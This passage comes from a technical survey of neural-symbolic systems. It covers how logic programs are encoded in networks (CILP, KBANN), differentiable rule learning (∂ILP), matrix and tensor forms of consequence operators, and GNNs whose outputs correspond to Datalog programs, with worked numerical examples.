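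The follow-up work does not seem to have closed the gap. Bader's 2009 dissertation has a long chapter on extracting propositional rules, but its chapter on first-order rules covers embedding, iteration and learning. Also in 2009, Hitzler and Kühnberger's *The Importance of Being Neural-Symbolic* described the first-order systems as a conceptual breakthrough but "severely limited in their scope and applicability", and saw no straightforward way to improve them. In a 2016 talk, Hitzler summed up the results of Fine Blend as "Very small toy problems only!" and said that hardly anyone was working on first-order integration. Later researchers obtained readable first-order rules differently. For example, *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics* (Gao, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) learns them from relational facts by making the semantics of logic programs differentiable.

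## Training a network that starts from a program

Bader and colleagues wanted Fine Blend to take in a program, improve it with data and return better rules. Researchers had built systems for this whole cycle in the 1990s for programs with finitely many atoms. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) lists the steps: translate background knowledge into a network, train the network on examples, run it, and extract rules from it. The extracted rules explain the network's behaviour and let the learned knowledge be reused.

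### Sigmoid units that still compute T_P

Back-propagation changes the weights by −η∇E, where E is the network's error on the examples, ∇E is its gradient and η is a small positive number. A threshold unit's output is constant on each side of its jump, so the gradient is 0 almost everywhere and the weights do not change.

CILP (Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming), which Garcez and Zaverucha (1999) presented in *The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system*, keeps the layout of Hölldobler and Kalinke's translation, with one hidden unit per rule. The hidden and output units now compute

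h(x) = 2/(1 + e^(−βx)) − 1,

which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The user chooses a number A_min between 0 and 1. An activation of at least A_min means true, one of at most −A_min means false, and the zone in between has no meaning.

França, Zaverucha and d'Avila Garcez (2013), in *Fast Relational Learning using Bottom Clause Propositionalization with Artificial Neural Networks*, restate the weights, which are those of the exact translation multiplied by a positive number W. The threshold of a rule with k literals in its body, and that of an atom that heads μ rules, are

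θ_rule = ½(1 + A_min)(k − 1)W and θ_atom = ½(1 + A_min)(1 − μ)W.

França and colleagues print these as biases to be added, but they work only as thresholds to be subtracted.

If a rule's body is true, each literal contributes at least A_min·W, so the unit's potential is at least

k·A_min·W − θ_rule = ½W(k(A_min − 1) + A_min + 1).

If one literal fails, the potential is at most (k − 1)W − A_min·W − θ_rule, which is exactly the negative of that number. The same calculation works for the "or" in an output unit, with μ in place of k. Let m be the largest k or μ in the program. All units then stay out of the meaningless zone if

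W ≥ (2/β) · ln((1 + A_min)/(1 − A_min)) / (m(A_min − 1) + A_min + 1).

The denominator must be positive, so A_min must exceed (m − 1)/(m + 1). Under these conditions the network computes one step of T_P from every state that has a meaning, and the resulting state also has a meaning.

Take the program A, C ← A ∧ ¬B, C ← ¬A ∧ B from the exact translation. Here m = 2, so A_min must exceed 1/3. With A_min = 0.6 and β = 1, the bound is W ≥ 3.47, and W = 4 will do. The two rules for C get threshold 3.2 and the fact gets −3.2. The output units of A, B and C get 0, 3.2 and −3.2. Starting with every atom false, the network goes through these states:

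| Round | A | B | C | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | ∅ |
| 1 | 0.951 | −0.922 | −0.970 | {A} |
| 2 | 0.951 | −0.922 | 0.913 | {A, C} |
| 3 | 0.951 | −0.922 | 0.913 | {A, C} |

d'Avila Garcez, Zaverucha and da Silva, in *Applying the Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming System*, state the general results for an early version of CILP. A suitable W exists for every program without variables, and for acceptable programs the recurrent network converges just as T_P does.

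Large weights make the logic safer but slow learning. In the example, the unit for C ← A ∧ ¬B has potential 4.8 when its body is true, and its slope there is 0.016. With W = 20 the slope would be below 10⁻¹⁰. França and colleagues solved this problem in their successor system, CILP++, by shrinking all weights and biases before training. They divide each layer's values by the largest weight in the network times the square root of the number of units in the layer below.

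They describe this step as maintaining the integrity of the background knowledge, but it does not preserve T_P. In the example, it changes 4 to 0.577 and 3.2 to 0.462, and the slope rises to 0.44. The output for C is now 0.13 when exactly one of A and B is true and 0.10 otherwise. Both values are positive and far below 0.6, so the network barely reflects the two rules even before training begins.

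### KBANN

*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes a similar system called KBANN. Its layers follow the hierarchy of the rules, with given facts as input units, intermediate conclusions as hidden units and final conclusions as output units. The rules must be acyclic and free of variables. A single pass through a KBANN network covers every level of the program, whereas CILP's core computes one step of inference and needs the loop to go further.

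Its units take values between 0 and 1. The weights and thresholds are again those of the exact translation, multiplied by a number ω, as in the early version of CILP. The bias subtracted from a unit's input is thus (P − ½)ω for a rule with P plain atoms and ω/2 for an "or". Towell and Shavlik found by experiment that ω = 4 works well. They credit McCulloch and Pitts, and Kleene, with translating rules into networks, and claim only the idea of training the resulting network.

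With ω = 4 the translation is not exact, because a rule with one unsatisfied atom has activation 0.12 instead of 0, and several near misses add up. One of the test problems has four rules for minus-35, a DNA pattern near the start of a gene. The sequence CATGACA, beginning at position −37, fails each rule by one letter. The "or" unit then receives 4 · 4 · 0.12 = 1.9 against a bias of 2, and outputs 0.48. A fifth near miss would raise the output above one half. CILP's bound on W prevents this because it depends on the number of rules per head.

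Networks built from rules also start with outputs close to 0 or 1, sometimes wrongly. If an output is 0.99 and should be 0, the usual squared error gives an error signal of 0.99 · 0.99 · 0.01, or about 0.01, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there. Towell and Shavlik therefore switched to the cross-entropy error, whose signal is proportional to the difference between the output and its target, here 0.99.

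### The DNA experiments

Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on two problems from molecular biology. One concerned promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes. The other concerned splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts out superfluous DNA while making a protein. A colleague, M. Noordewier, took the rules for both problems from the biological literature.

| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
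|---|---|---|
| Examples | 106, half of them promoters | 3,190 |
| Letters per example | 57 | 60 |
| Rules | 14 | 23 |
| Correct before training | 50% | 61% |
| KBANN's error against a standard network, few examples | about 20 points lower | about 20 points lower |
| The same, largest training set | about 4 points lower | about 2 points higher |

The promoter rules were too strict to recognise any of the 53 promoters, so their 50% accuracy came from classifying every example as a non-promoter. They were still a good starting point. With 15 training examples, KBANN came within five percentage points of the error it reached with 80, while a standard network needed more than 50. With 80 examples, KBANN's error was 7.5%, against 14.2% for FOCL, a system that revises the rules directly. CILP later had practically the same error on the promoters, 7.52%, but it trained on all but one of the examples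 each time.

On splice junctions, the advantage disappeared as data accumulated. Towell and Shavlik suggest that this happened because the rules were sparse, and that the rules may also have kept the network from finding a quite different and better solution. The ranking also depends on how errors are counted. Their comparison of seven systems counted an example as an error only if a system got it wrong in most of eleven trials. By that measure, KBANN was slightly ahead of the standard network when trained on about 900 examples. With simple averages, KBANN was 1.2 points behind.

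Towell and Shavlik ran further tests on the promoters to find where the advantage came from. A network with KBANN's connections but random weights did no better than a standard one. A standard network that initially responded mostly to the letters mentioned in the rules did better, but not as well as KBANN. The advantage evidently comes from the starting weights and the layout together. They also damaged the rules on purpose. Adding one irrelevant condition for every two existing ones did little harm, but when they reversed 30% of the conditions, KBANN fell behind the standard network.

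### What training preserves

The proofs for CILP hold for the weights that the translation sets. Nothing in back-propagation keeps the weights within the bounds.

In the example, the unit for C ← A ∧ ¬B has weights 4 and −4 and threshold 3.2. When A and B are both true, its potential is −3.2 and it is off. If training moves the weights to 5.6 and −2.4 and the threshold to 1.6, the potential becomes 1.6 and the activation 0.66, which counts as true. The unit now fires whenever A is true, regardless of B, so it computes C ← A. If the weights instead shrink to 2.8 and −2.8 and the threshold rises to 4.4, the activation when the body is true is only 0.54, which is too low to count as true, so the rule no longer derives C.

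These are changes of 30% to 50%, which a rule with two conditions can just about absorb. Longer rules break much sooner. Consider KBANN's rule that minus-35 holds if the letters TTGACA occur from position −36. It has six conditions, so its bias is 22:

| Weight of each condition | All six true | Five true |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 − 22 = 2, on | 20 − 22 = −2, off |
| 4.5 | 27 − 22 = 5, on | 22.5 − 22 = 0.5, on |
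| 3.5 | 21 − 22 = −1, off | 17.5 − 22 = −4.5, off |

A rule with P plain atoms stops firing when all its weights fall by more than the fraction 1/(2P), and fires with one atom missing when they rise by more than 1/(2(P − 1)). The longest promoter rule has 17 conditions, so it stops firing if all its weights fall by 3%.

Training can also add conditions to a clause. CILP connects every input unit to every hidden unit, with weights near zero where the program has no literal. If training gives C's input unit a strongly negative weight into the hidden unit for C ← A ∧ ¬B, the network computes C ← A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C and alternates between {A} and {A, C}. CILP trains only the feed-forward part and keeps the recurrent connections fixed at 1, so if C is never true at the input in the training examples, the network may fit them all despite having lost its fixed point.

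d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn in general terms that a knowledge base encoded in the weights may disappear with more and more training, and that no theorem guarantees the opposite. França and colleagues report that initial weights "tend to fade away over time", and they counter this by also presenting the background rules as training examples. Neither paper gives a figure.

The promoter experiment does allow a rough estimate, though. Before training, the network rejects all 53 promoters, as its rules do. After training, it generally classifies all of its training examples correctly, so its agreement with the original program on the final conclusion falls from 100% to about 50% of those examples. The training was meant to change these answers, because the program was wrong about the promoters. Low agreement therefore does not mean that the rules were useless. It would be more informative to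 compare the intermediate units, such as minus-35, with the rules they started from.

### Reading the rules back

Finding out what the network computes after training requires extracting a program from it. An extracted program is sound if the network makes every prediction that the rules derive, and complete if the rules derive every prediction that the network makes.

An exact program always exists, because the algorithm of Inoue and colleagues can write one from the network's rounded outputs on all 2^m interpretations of its m atoms. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues state the corresponding theorem that every three-layer network of this kind computes the consequence operator of some program. The rounding matters if the network runs in a loop, because a trained unit may output 0.3, which represents neither true nor false, and the next round will use that value unless the input units round it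 first.

The exhaustive method is impractical for realistic inputs, since there are 4⁵⁷, or about 2 × 10³⁴, sequences of 57 letters. The search can be much shorter if each input pushes the output in only one direction. Once a set of conditions is enough to switch on such an output, every larger set is also enough and can be skipped. França and colleagues describe CILP's extraction algorithm, which splits the trained network into "regular" parts, in which no unit has both positive and negative outgoing connections. The extraction is sound for all networks but complete only for regular ones. In other networks it can miss rules, for example when an output needs contributions from two parts and neither is enough alone.

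The example network is not regular even before training, because A has weight 4 into one rule for C and −4 into the other.

Even a perfect extraction can produce many more rules than the original program contained. With weights of 4.5, the TTGACA unit fires on any five of its six letters, so the original rule becomes six rules with five conditions each. The single condition "at least five of these six" is equivalent and shorter, and Towell and Shavlik's rule language already allows conditions of this form. Their paper *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* reports that rules extracted from trained KBANN networks came close to the networks' accuracy and did better than rules that another system had refined directly.

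In 2010, Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler published algorithms for finding the simplest program with a given operator. If the operator comes from a definite program, meaning one without negation, this simplest program is unique. For each atom, the method finds the minimal sets of atoms from which the operator derives it, and writes one rule for each set. Any other definite program with the same operator contains these rules plus redundant ones. For example, given the operator of the program with rules C ← A and C ← A ∧ B, the method recovers only C ← A.

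With negation there may be several equally simple answers. The rules

a ← p ∧ ¬q, a ← q ∧ ¬r, a ← r ∧ ¬p

derive a whenever p, q and r do not all have the same truth value. So do the rules

a ← p ∧ ¬r, a ← r ∧ ¬q, a ← q ∧ ¬p.

Both programs have three rules with two conditions each, but they share no rules. If an engineer encodes the first and an extraction method returns the second, every rule has changed, even though the network may not have learned anything.

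### Frozen or free weights

Freezing all the weights keeps the proof valid, but the network cannot learn. If training can change every weight, the original program no longer describes the network, and someone has to extract a new program whenever they need a description.

There are compromises. In the splice-junction network, Towell and Shavlik froze the units that merely state definitions, such as "Y means C or T", and trained the rest. This makes sense because no data could show that a definition is wrong. They also tried a penalty on departures from the initial weights, which adds

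λ · (w − w₀)² / (1 + (w − w₀)²)

to the error for each weight w that started at w₀. A change of 1 costs half of λ and a change of 5 costs 96% of it, so a weight that has to move a long way can do so at little extra cost, while most of the others stay near their rules. They expected this to make the trained network easier to interpret, but did not use the penalty in the experiments above.

Freezing the hidden units of selected rules only partly protects those rules during training. A frozen hidden unit still computes whether the rule's body is true, but the output unit also receives signals from other hidden units, and training can give these negative weights that outweigh the frozen unit's contribution. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) uses such negative weights deliberately, to let one rule take priority over another. Keeping a rule in force would require limiting what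 all the other units can contribute to its head.

Another approach, which d'Avila Garcez and Odense call soft encoding, leaves the weights free and puts the knowledge into the training objective. The objective penalizes every output that violates a rule, so the network is trained to follow the rules as well as fit the data. Where the two conflict, training can settle on a compromise. But there is no proof that the trained network obeys the rules, and it may satisfy them in an unintended way, for example by giving the atoms a different meaning from the one the programmer had in mind.

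With a strong encoding, users can also repeat the cycle by translating the extracted program into a new network. This resets all the weights and thresholds, so the guarantee holds again, now for the revised rules. The new network lacks anything the extraction missed.

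## Consequence operators made differentiable

CILP encodes a program in a network's weights, where training can erase it. Other systems keep the inference step fixed and learn which rules to use. They let truth values range from 0 to 1 so that back-propagation can compute gradients. The rules come from an explicit list, so in principle it is easy to see which ones the network has learned.

### Choosing rules by gradient descent

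*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) presents such a system, ∂ILP, for Datalog programs without negation. It receives background facts, positive examples that the learned program should derive, and negative examples that it should not. In one task, the facts are p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(c,d), and the predicate q should hold for the six pairs in alphabetical order, such as (a,b) and (a,d), but for none of the other ten. The system has to learn that q is the transitive closure of p.

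The user supplies two templates for each predicate that the system has to define. A template fixes how many variables may occur only in the body, and whether the body uses learned predicates. ∂ILP writes out every rule that fits, always with exactly two body atoms, and discards useless ones, such as rules whose head reappears in the body. In the example, 8 rules fit a template with no extra variable and only given predicates, and 58 fit a template with one extra variable and a learned predicate. Learning then works as follows:

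1. Every pair of rules, one from each template, gets a weight. The example has 8 · 58 = 464 weights. A softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1.
2. To apply a rule, the network multiplies the values of its two body atoms. If the body has an extra variable, the network does this for every constant and keeps the largest product.
3. Each pair of rules gives an atom the larger of its two rules' values.
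4. The network averages these values over all pairs, using the softmax weights. Call the result b.
5. An atom with the old value a gets the new value a + b − ab.
6. The network repeats steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, T, which the user chooses in advance. The cross-entropy between its predictions and the labels of the examples is the loss, and its gradient adjusts the weights.

Because an atom keeps its old value in step 5, the network computes a soft version of I ∪ T_P(I) rather than of T_P(I). For a definite program, iterating either operator from the program's facts leads to the same least model.

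Evans and Grefenstette work through step 2 for the rule r(X,Y) ← p(X,Z) ∧ q(Z,Y) with two constants, a and b. Let p(a,a) = 1, p(a,b) = 0.9, q(a,a) = 0.1, q(b,a) = 0.2 and q(b,b) = 0.8, and let all other atoms be 0. Then r(a,b) is 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72, with Z = b, and r(a,a) is the larger of 1 · 0.1 (Z = a) and 0.9 · 0.2 (Z = b), which is 0.18.

Suppose this rule has weight 0.75 and r(X,Y) ← p(X,Y) has the remaining 0.25. ∂ILP repeats the body atom of the shorter rule, so it squares the value of p(X,Y).

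| | r(a,a) | r(a,b) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule with p and q | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Rule with p only | 1 | 0.81 |
| Weighted average, and value after step 1 | 0.385 | 0.743 |
| Value after step 2 | 0.622 | 0.934 |
| Value after step 3 | 0.767 | 0.983 |

Ordinary inference would finish after one step, since p and q never change. The soft version keeps deriving the same atoms from the same evidence, and their values rise each time.

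### A mixture of programs is not a program

The softened operator is still monotone, because products, maxima, weighted averages and a + b − ab never decrease when their inputs increase. The values therefore never decrease from one step to the next, and they converge. If one pair of rules has all the weight and every fact is 0 or 1, the values stay 0 or 1. The network then carries out ordinary inference and reaches the least model if the number of steps T is large enough.

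If the weights are spread out, the network no longer converges to the least model of the intended program. Once an atom's average b is positive, b never falls, and each further step multiplies the atom's distance from 1 by at most 1 − b, so the atom's value approaches 1. A softmax never assigns a weight of exactly 0, so in the limit the network derives everything that follows from all the candidate rules together, whatever weights it has learned. The weights affect only the speed, so what the trained network derives in practice depends on T. Taking the larger of a and b in step 5 would avoid this, but Evans and Grefenstette found that it impeded the gradients. On one task, defining the even numbers with the help of the odd ones, the change reduced the share of successful runs from 100% to 34%.

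They interpret a softmax weight as the probability that a pair of rules is the right definition. The network does not average the predictions of the possible programs, however. Take the facts s(a), e(a,b) and f(b,c) and two candidate definitions of t:

t(X) ← s(X), t(X) ← t(Y) ∧ e(Y,X)

and

t(X) ← s(X), t(X) ← t(Y) ∧ f(Y,X).

The definition with e derives t(a) and t(b), and the one with f derives only t(a). Neither derives t(c), so an average of their predictions gives t(c) the value 0. With weight ½ on each definition, the network gives t(b) the value 0.5 after two steps, and t(c) the value 0.25 after three and 0.53 after four. It uses e to get from a to b and f to get from b to c, as a program with all the rules would.

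This does not matter when training settles on one definition. On examples without errors, ∂ILP's weights ended up on a single choice unless the run got stuck. When the labels contain errors, the weights can stay spread out. Evans and Grefenstette then extract a program by keeping every rule with a probability above 0.1, a threshold they call arbitrary. The extracted program is not guaranteed to make the same predictions as the network.

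### Twenty small tasks

In 2017 Evans and Grefenstette tested ∂ILP on 20 tasks about arithmetic, lists, family trees and graphs. They trained it 200 times on each task, starting from different random weights, and counted a run as successful if its error on unseen data was below 0.0001. Every run succeeded on 11 of the tasks, including graph connectedness. The hardest were the two Fizz-Buzz tasks, recognising multiples of 3 (10% of runs succeeded) and of 5 (14%). Metagol, a symbolic system, solved 17 of the 20 tasks within a day. On the other three, recursive rules made it loop forever on cyclic data.

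A user can mitigate the low success rates by running the system many times and keeping the run with the lowest training loss. ∂ILP's rules contain no constants, so it cannot memorise examples. It learned a correct definition of the multiples of 3 from the numbers 0 to 6, and invented the relations "two more than" and "three more than" to express it. The extracted rules work for numbers of any size, although the network itself derives only what follows within T steps.

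Systems that must fit every example fail when some are mislabelled. ∂ILP minimises a loss, so it can leave some examples unexplained. Evans and Grefenstette swapped a share of the positive and negative examples in six tasks. With 10% swapped, the mean squared error was 0.000 in four tasks, 0.005 for connectedness and 0.065 for the relation "son". With 20% swapped, it ranged from 0.005 to 0.171.

Memory was the main limit on ∂ILP. By Evans and Grefenstette's formula, the example with p and q, which has 4 constants and T = 3, needs about 276,000 numbers. The requirement grows with the cube of the number of constants, so with 100 constants the example would need 2.8 billion. They first tried one weight per rule instead of one per pair, which would reduce the 464 weights to 66, but that version got stuck on the harder tasks. Because of the memory limit, they allowed only predicates with at most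 two arguments and did not test ∂ILP on the larger standard datasets.

### The consequence operator as a matrix

∂ILP searches for rules. If the rules are already known, a single matrix can apply them all at once. Sakama, Inoue and Sato introduced such a representation in 2017, and *Partial Evaluation of Logic Programs in Vector Spaces* (Sakama, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) revised it. For a definite program without variables in which no two rules share a head, the program matrix M has a row and a column for every atom. If the rule for an atom has m body atoms, its row has 1/m in the columns of those atoms and 0 elsewhere. For a fact, the row has a 1 in the atom's own column. Multiplying M by a vector of truth values, then setting every entry of at least 1 to 1 and all others to 0, applies the rules once.

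Their example is p ← q, q ← p ∧ r, r ← s and the fact s. With the atoms in the order p, q, r, s, the matrix is

| | p | q | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| q | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| r | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The iteration starts from the facts, (0, 0, 0, 1). One multiplication gives (0, 0, 1, 1). The next gives (0, ½, 1, 1), but the threshold sets the ½ to 0, so the vector stays at (0, 0, 1, 1). It represents {r, s}, the least model.

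The matrix encodes the fact s as the rule s ← s, so it computes the operator of a slightly different program. This operator derives nothing from the empty set, whereas T_P derives s. The difference doesn't show when the computation starts from the facts. The 2017 version instead used a special atom for "true" and could start from the empty set.

In general, a single row cannot hold two rules for the same atom, for the same reason that a single threshold unit cannot. Sakama and colleagues therefore give each rule a new atom and define the original atom as the "or" of the new ones. The new atoms play the same role as the hidden units in Hölldobler and Kalinke's network, and the weights are the same up to scaling. However, the threshold of 1 leaves no margin for rounding error. In double precision, adding 1/10 ten times gives slightly less than 1, so a rule with ten body atoms can fail. A threshold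 of 1 − 1/(2m) for each rule, where m is its number of body atoms, would fix this.

The matrices are large, but almost all their entries are zero, so Nguyen Quoc, Inoue and Sakama (2020), in *Enhancing Linear Algebraic Computation of Logic Programs Using Sparse Representation*, stored only the nonzero ones. For a random definite program with 20,000 atoms and 320,000 rules, their method found the least model in 1.06 seconds, compared with 109 seconds for a direct implementation of T_P and 34 seconds for the solver Clasp. Clasp is not the strongest baseline here because it is built to search for stable models, which is much harder than finding the least model of a definite program.

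Negation removes the advantage. Nguyen Quoc and colleagues replace each negated atom b with a new atom that means "not b", try every combination of values for the new atoms, compute the least model for each, and keep the consistent ones, which are the stable models. With k negated atoms, the computation has up to 2^k columns. Their tests stopped at k = 8, or at most 256 columns, whereas 30 negated atoms could require about a billion.

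### Searching for models by gradient descent

Gradient descent offers a way around this enumeration. For a program without variables, let v be a vector of truth values between 0 and 1. A plain body atom with value v is false to the degree 1 − v and a negated one to the degree v. Define

body value = max(0, 1 − sum of the degrees of falsity in the body),
F(v) for an atom = min(1, sum of the body values of its rules).

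If all entries of v are 0 or 1, F computes T_P exactly. Such a v therefore represents a supported model if and only if F(v) = v, and a computer can search for one by minimising the distance between v and F(v). *Differentiable Logic Programming for Distant Supervision* (Takemura and Inoue, 2024) and *Towards end-to-end ASP computation* (Sato, Takemura and Inoue, 2023) both prove this equivalence.

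Fractional vectors can pass the test too. One of Takemura and Inoue's examples is the program

a ← c ∧ ¬b, a ← a, b ← ¬a,

which has the supported models {a} and {b}. For the vector (t, 1 − t, 0), the rule a ← a returns t, the rule for b returns 1 − t, and the rule with c contributes nothing. So F(v) = v for every t from 0 to 1, and a search that reaches t = 0.4 has no reason to move on. Rounding helps in this case, except at t = ½. It cannot help with p ← ¬p, where ½ is again a fixed point and there is no supported model to round to.

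Sato and colleagues add a term to the cost that pushes every value towards 0 or 1. With the term v²(1 − v)² for each atom, the cost along the line (t, 1 − t, 0) becomes 2t²(1 − t)², which is 0 only at the two supported models. For p ← ¬p, the lowest possible cost is 1/16, so no vector counts as a supported model.

Acyclic programs need no such term. As with T_P, iterating F from any starting vector settles the values level by level, so the supported model is the only fixed point of F, even among fractional vectors. For definite programs with loops, F may have fractional fixed points, but iterating it from the empty set still leads to the least fixed point, because F agrees with T_P at every step.

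A supported model need not be stable. In the example, {a} is supported only by the rule a ← a. *Stable and Supported Semantics in Continuous Vector Spaces* (Aspis, Broda and colleagues, 2020) and earlier work by Takemura and Inoue had already treated the problem as a search for fixed points in a vector space. According to Sato and colleagues, these methods basically compute supported models, restrict the form of the program, and have no mechanism for excluding non-stable models.

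Sato and colleagues use loop formulas, which require that atoms supporting each other in a circle also have support from outside it. For the loop a ← a, the formula says that if a is true, then c ∧ ¬b must be true. The model {a} violates this formula, but {b} satisfies it. Lin and Zhao proved that the stable models are exactly the supported models that satisfy all loop formulas. A program can have exponentially many loop formulas, so Sato and colleagues use only a selection, and the search may return a model that is not stable. Finding even a supported model is NP-hard, and a search that gets stuck does not prove that no model exists. Sato and colleagues describe their implementation as preliminary and test it on small problems, including colouring a graph with three colours.

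The form of the soft "and" also affects the search. F uses the Łukasiewicz conjunction, which is 0 whenever the degrees of falsity add up to 1 or more, so it has no slope in that region. When Evans and Grefenstette tried the same conjunction in ∂ILP, every run failed on five of their 20 tasks.

### Tensor Logic

A program matrix has a row for every ground atom, so the variables have disappeared. Domingos (2025), in *Tensor Logic*, proposes a programming language that keeps them as indices. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A relation with two arguments becomes a matrix that has a 1 for every pair in the relation. The rule Aunt(x,z) ← Sister(x,y) ∧ Parent(y,z) becomes

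A_xz = H(Σ_y S_xy · P_yz),

where H(u) is 1 for u > 0 and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the people y who link x to z, and H reduces any positive count to 1. For 100 people, one product of two 100 × 100 matrices replaces the rule's million ground instances.

Compiling logic programs into tensor equations predates Domingos's work. *A tensorized logic programming language for large-scale data* (2019) introduced T-PRISM, which defines the meaning of probabilistic logic programs in terms of tensors. Domingos goes further and reduces everything to tensor equations, including the transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

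Exact Boolean tensors reproduce T_P step by step. To make reasoning more flexible, Domingos replaces each object by an embedding, a vector of D numbers, and represents a set of objects by the sum of their vectors. If the vectors are random and of length 1, the dot product of an object's vector with the sum is about 1 for members of the set and about 0 for other objects, with a standard deviation of √(N/D) for a set of N objects. Thresholding the dot product at ½ then determines membership. For 100 objects and 10,000 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.1 and errors are very rare. With 400 dimensions it is 0.5, and about one answer in six is wrong. Relations and rules have similar embeddings, and Domingos suggests rounding the results back to 0 and 1 after each rule to keep errors from accumulating.

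When embeddings are learned, similar objects get similar vectors and share conclusions. Domingos controls this sharing with a temperature T in the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x/T)). He argues that at T = 0 every object resembles only itself, so the reasoning is purely deductive and immune to hallucination. But as T approaches 0, the sigmoid approaches 1 for every positive x, so two objects with a similarity of 0.2 would count as the same. Subtracting ½ from x raises the threshold to ½, yet objects with a similarity of 0.8 would still share all their facts. Deduction is sound at T = 0 only if the embeddings keep different objects far enough apart, which training does not ensure.

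Domingos reports no experiments. Shah and Zadrozny (2026) ran the first in *Implementing Tensor Logic*. From 1,727 parent–child links among 1,972 people in the Bible, they derived all 33,945 ancestor pairs in 74 iterations. Because the method is exact, the experiment mainly shows how much computation it needs. The run took 163 seconds. Each iteration multiplies two dense matrices, for a total of about 570 billion multiplications. If everyone has at most two recorded parents, a program that stored only the true pairs would combine fewer than 70,000 pairs of facts.

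Shah and Zadrozny's large test used FB15k-237, a collection of facts about 14,541 entities. The embeddings had only 256 dimensions, and with random vectors a set of 64 objects would already have a deviation of ½, so they trained the embeddings instead. The system ranked all entities as answers to each query, and its score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer. It scored 0.307 on the standard test. It scored 0.335 on 1,000 queries that required combining two relations, after they had removed the direct links from the training data. A system that always ranked the correct answer third would score 0.333. Chaining relations thus works to some extent without direct examples, but the results are plausible guesses, not the sound deductions of the Boolean version.

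### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Takemura and Inoue use fixed rules to train a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each training example is a pair of images labelled only with the sum of their digits. The rules list all 100 combinations of two digits with their sums. The loss compares the rules' conclusion with the given sum, and its gradient passes back through the rules into the network. In their experiments, this method was faster than systems that call a symbolic solver during training, and it matched or exceeded their accuracy.

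Such training can satisfy the rules with the wrong concepts. d'Avila Garcez and Odense mention these solutions, which are usually called reasoning shortcuts. Suppose that every training sum combines an even digit with an odd one. A network that swaps 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on adds one to the even digit and subtracts one from the odd digit, so all its training sums are correct. But it reads 2 + 4 as 3 + 5 and outputs 8. The rules are correct, and the training loss does not reveal the error.

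Evans and Grefenstette found shortcuts when they let ∂ILP learn what the images stand for along with the rules. When the task was to tell whether two images show the same digit, the system sometimes swapped ones and twos, which didn't affect the answer. For the predecessor relation, it learned to read each digit n as 9 − n and then apply the successor relation. It read images of 5 and 4 as 4 and 5, so its answer was correct. Someone who read only the extracted rule would conclude that the network had learned the successor relation, although it computes the predecessor relation on the images.

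Removing a shortcut takes data that break the symmetry, because the shortcut fits any amount of data of the same kind. For the sums, a single example with two even digits is enough if the training data include every combination of an even and an odd digit. For the predecessor relation, one image with the label 0 rules out the reversed reading. Where the digits can be exchanged freely, as in the test for equal digits, each digit but one needs its own label.

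## Graph neural networks read as consequence operators

Most of the systems above build a network from a program or a list of candidate rules. One can also start from a trained network and ask which program it computes. Attempts to do this by reading rules out of Fine Blend and CILP had difficulties. The question has a much cleaner answer for some graph neural networks (GNNs), which compute on the vertices and edges of a graph and use the same weights at every vertex. Because no weight belongs to a particular ground atom, one network accepts graphs of any size, and the rules read from it can contain variables.

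GNNs are often used to predict missing facts in knowledge graphs, which are large collections of facts such as "Dostoevsky wrote *The Idiot*". *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2022) proposed a family of GNNs whose predictions are all inferences in Datalog. *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2023) widened the family and proved that each member computes the consequence operator of a Datalog program.

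### From facts to a coloured graph and back

A dataset D is a finite set of facts with one or two arguments. Its encoding, enc(D), is a graph with

- a vertex for every constant,
- an edge of colour c from a to b for every fact E^c(a,b), so that each two-place predicate has its own colour,
- a vector at every vertex a, with a 1 in position i if U_i(a) is in D and a 0 otherwise.

A network with L layers keeps the edges and replaces the vectors layer by layer:

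v_ℓ = σ( A_ℓ v_(ℓ−1) + Σ_c B_ℓ^c · agg{ u_(ℓ−1) : v has a c-edge to u } + b_ℓ ).

The matrix A_ℓ weights the vertex's own vector, and B_ℓ^c weights what its neighbours along c-edges contribute. The aggregation function agg takes the sum or the maximum of the neighbours' vectors, coordinate by coordinate, and returns 0 if there are no neighbours. After the last layer, a threshold turns every number into 0 or 1, and the decoder dec reads each 1 as a fact. The whole transformation is

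T_N(D) = dec(N(enc(D))).

A program P is sound for a network N if T_P(D) ⊆ T_N(D) for every dataset D, complete if the opposite inclusion holds for every D, and equivalent to N if T_N(D) = T_P(D) for every D. Equivalence is the strictest grade of agreement, and the triviality objection does not apply because the encoding is fixed in advance.

Since the edges never change, T_N returns all of D's two-place facts. For the equation to hold literally, P needs a copying rule E^c(x,y) ← E^c(x,y) for each colour. The 2023 theorem omits these rules, but this does not affect the predictions.

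### A one-layer network and its rules

Suppose the constants are scientific papers, with one colour, "cites", and two one-place predicates, R for "retracted" and S for "suspect". Let the network have one layer, sum aggregation, threshold 1 and the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by 0. It copies R unchanged, and its output for S is

S′(x) = ReLU( 0.6·R(x) + 0.2·S(x) + 0.5·n ),

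where n is the number of retracted papers that x cites. If x is not yet suspect, the values are:

| Retracted papers cited | x not retracted | x retracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500.6 |

If x is already suspect, every value rises by 0.2, which lifts none of them over the threshold. Apart from the copying rules, the equivalent program is

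S(x) ← R(x) ∧ cites(x,y) ∧ R(y).
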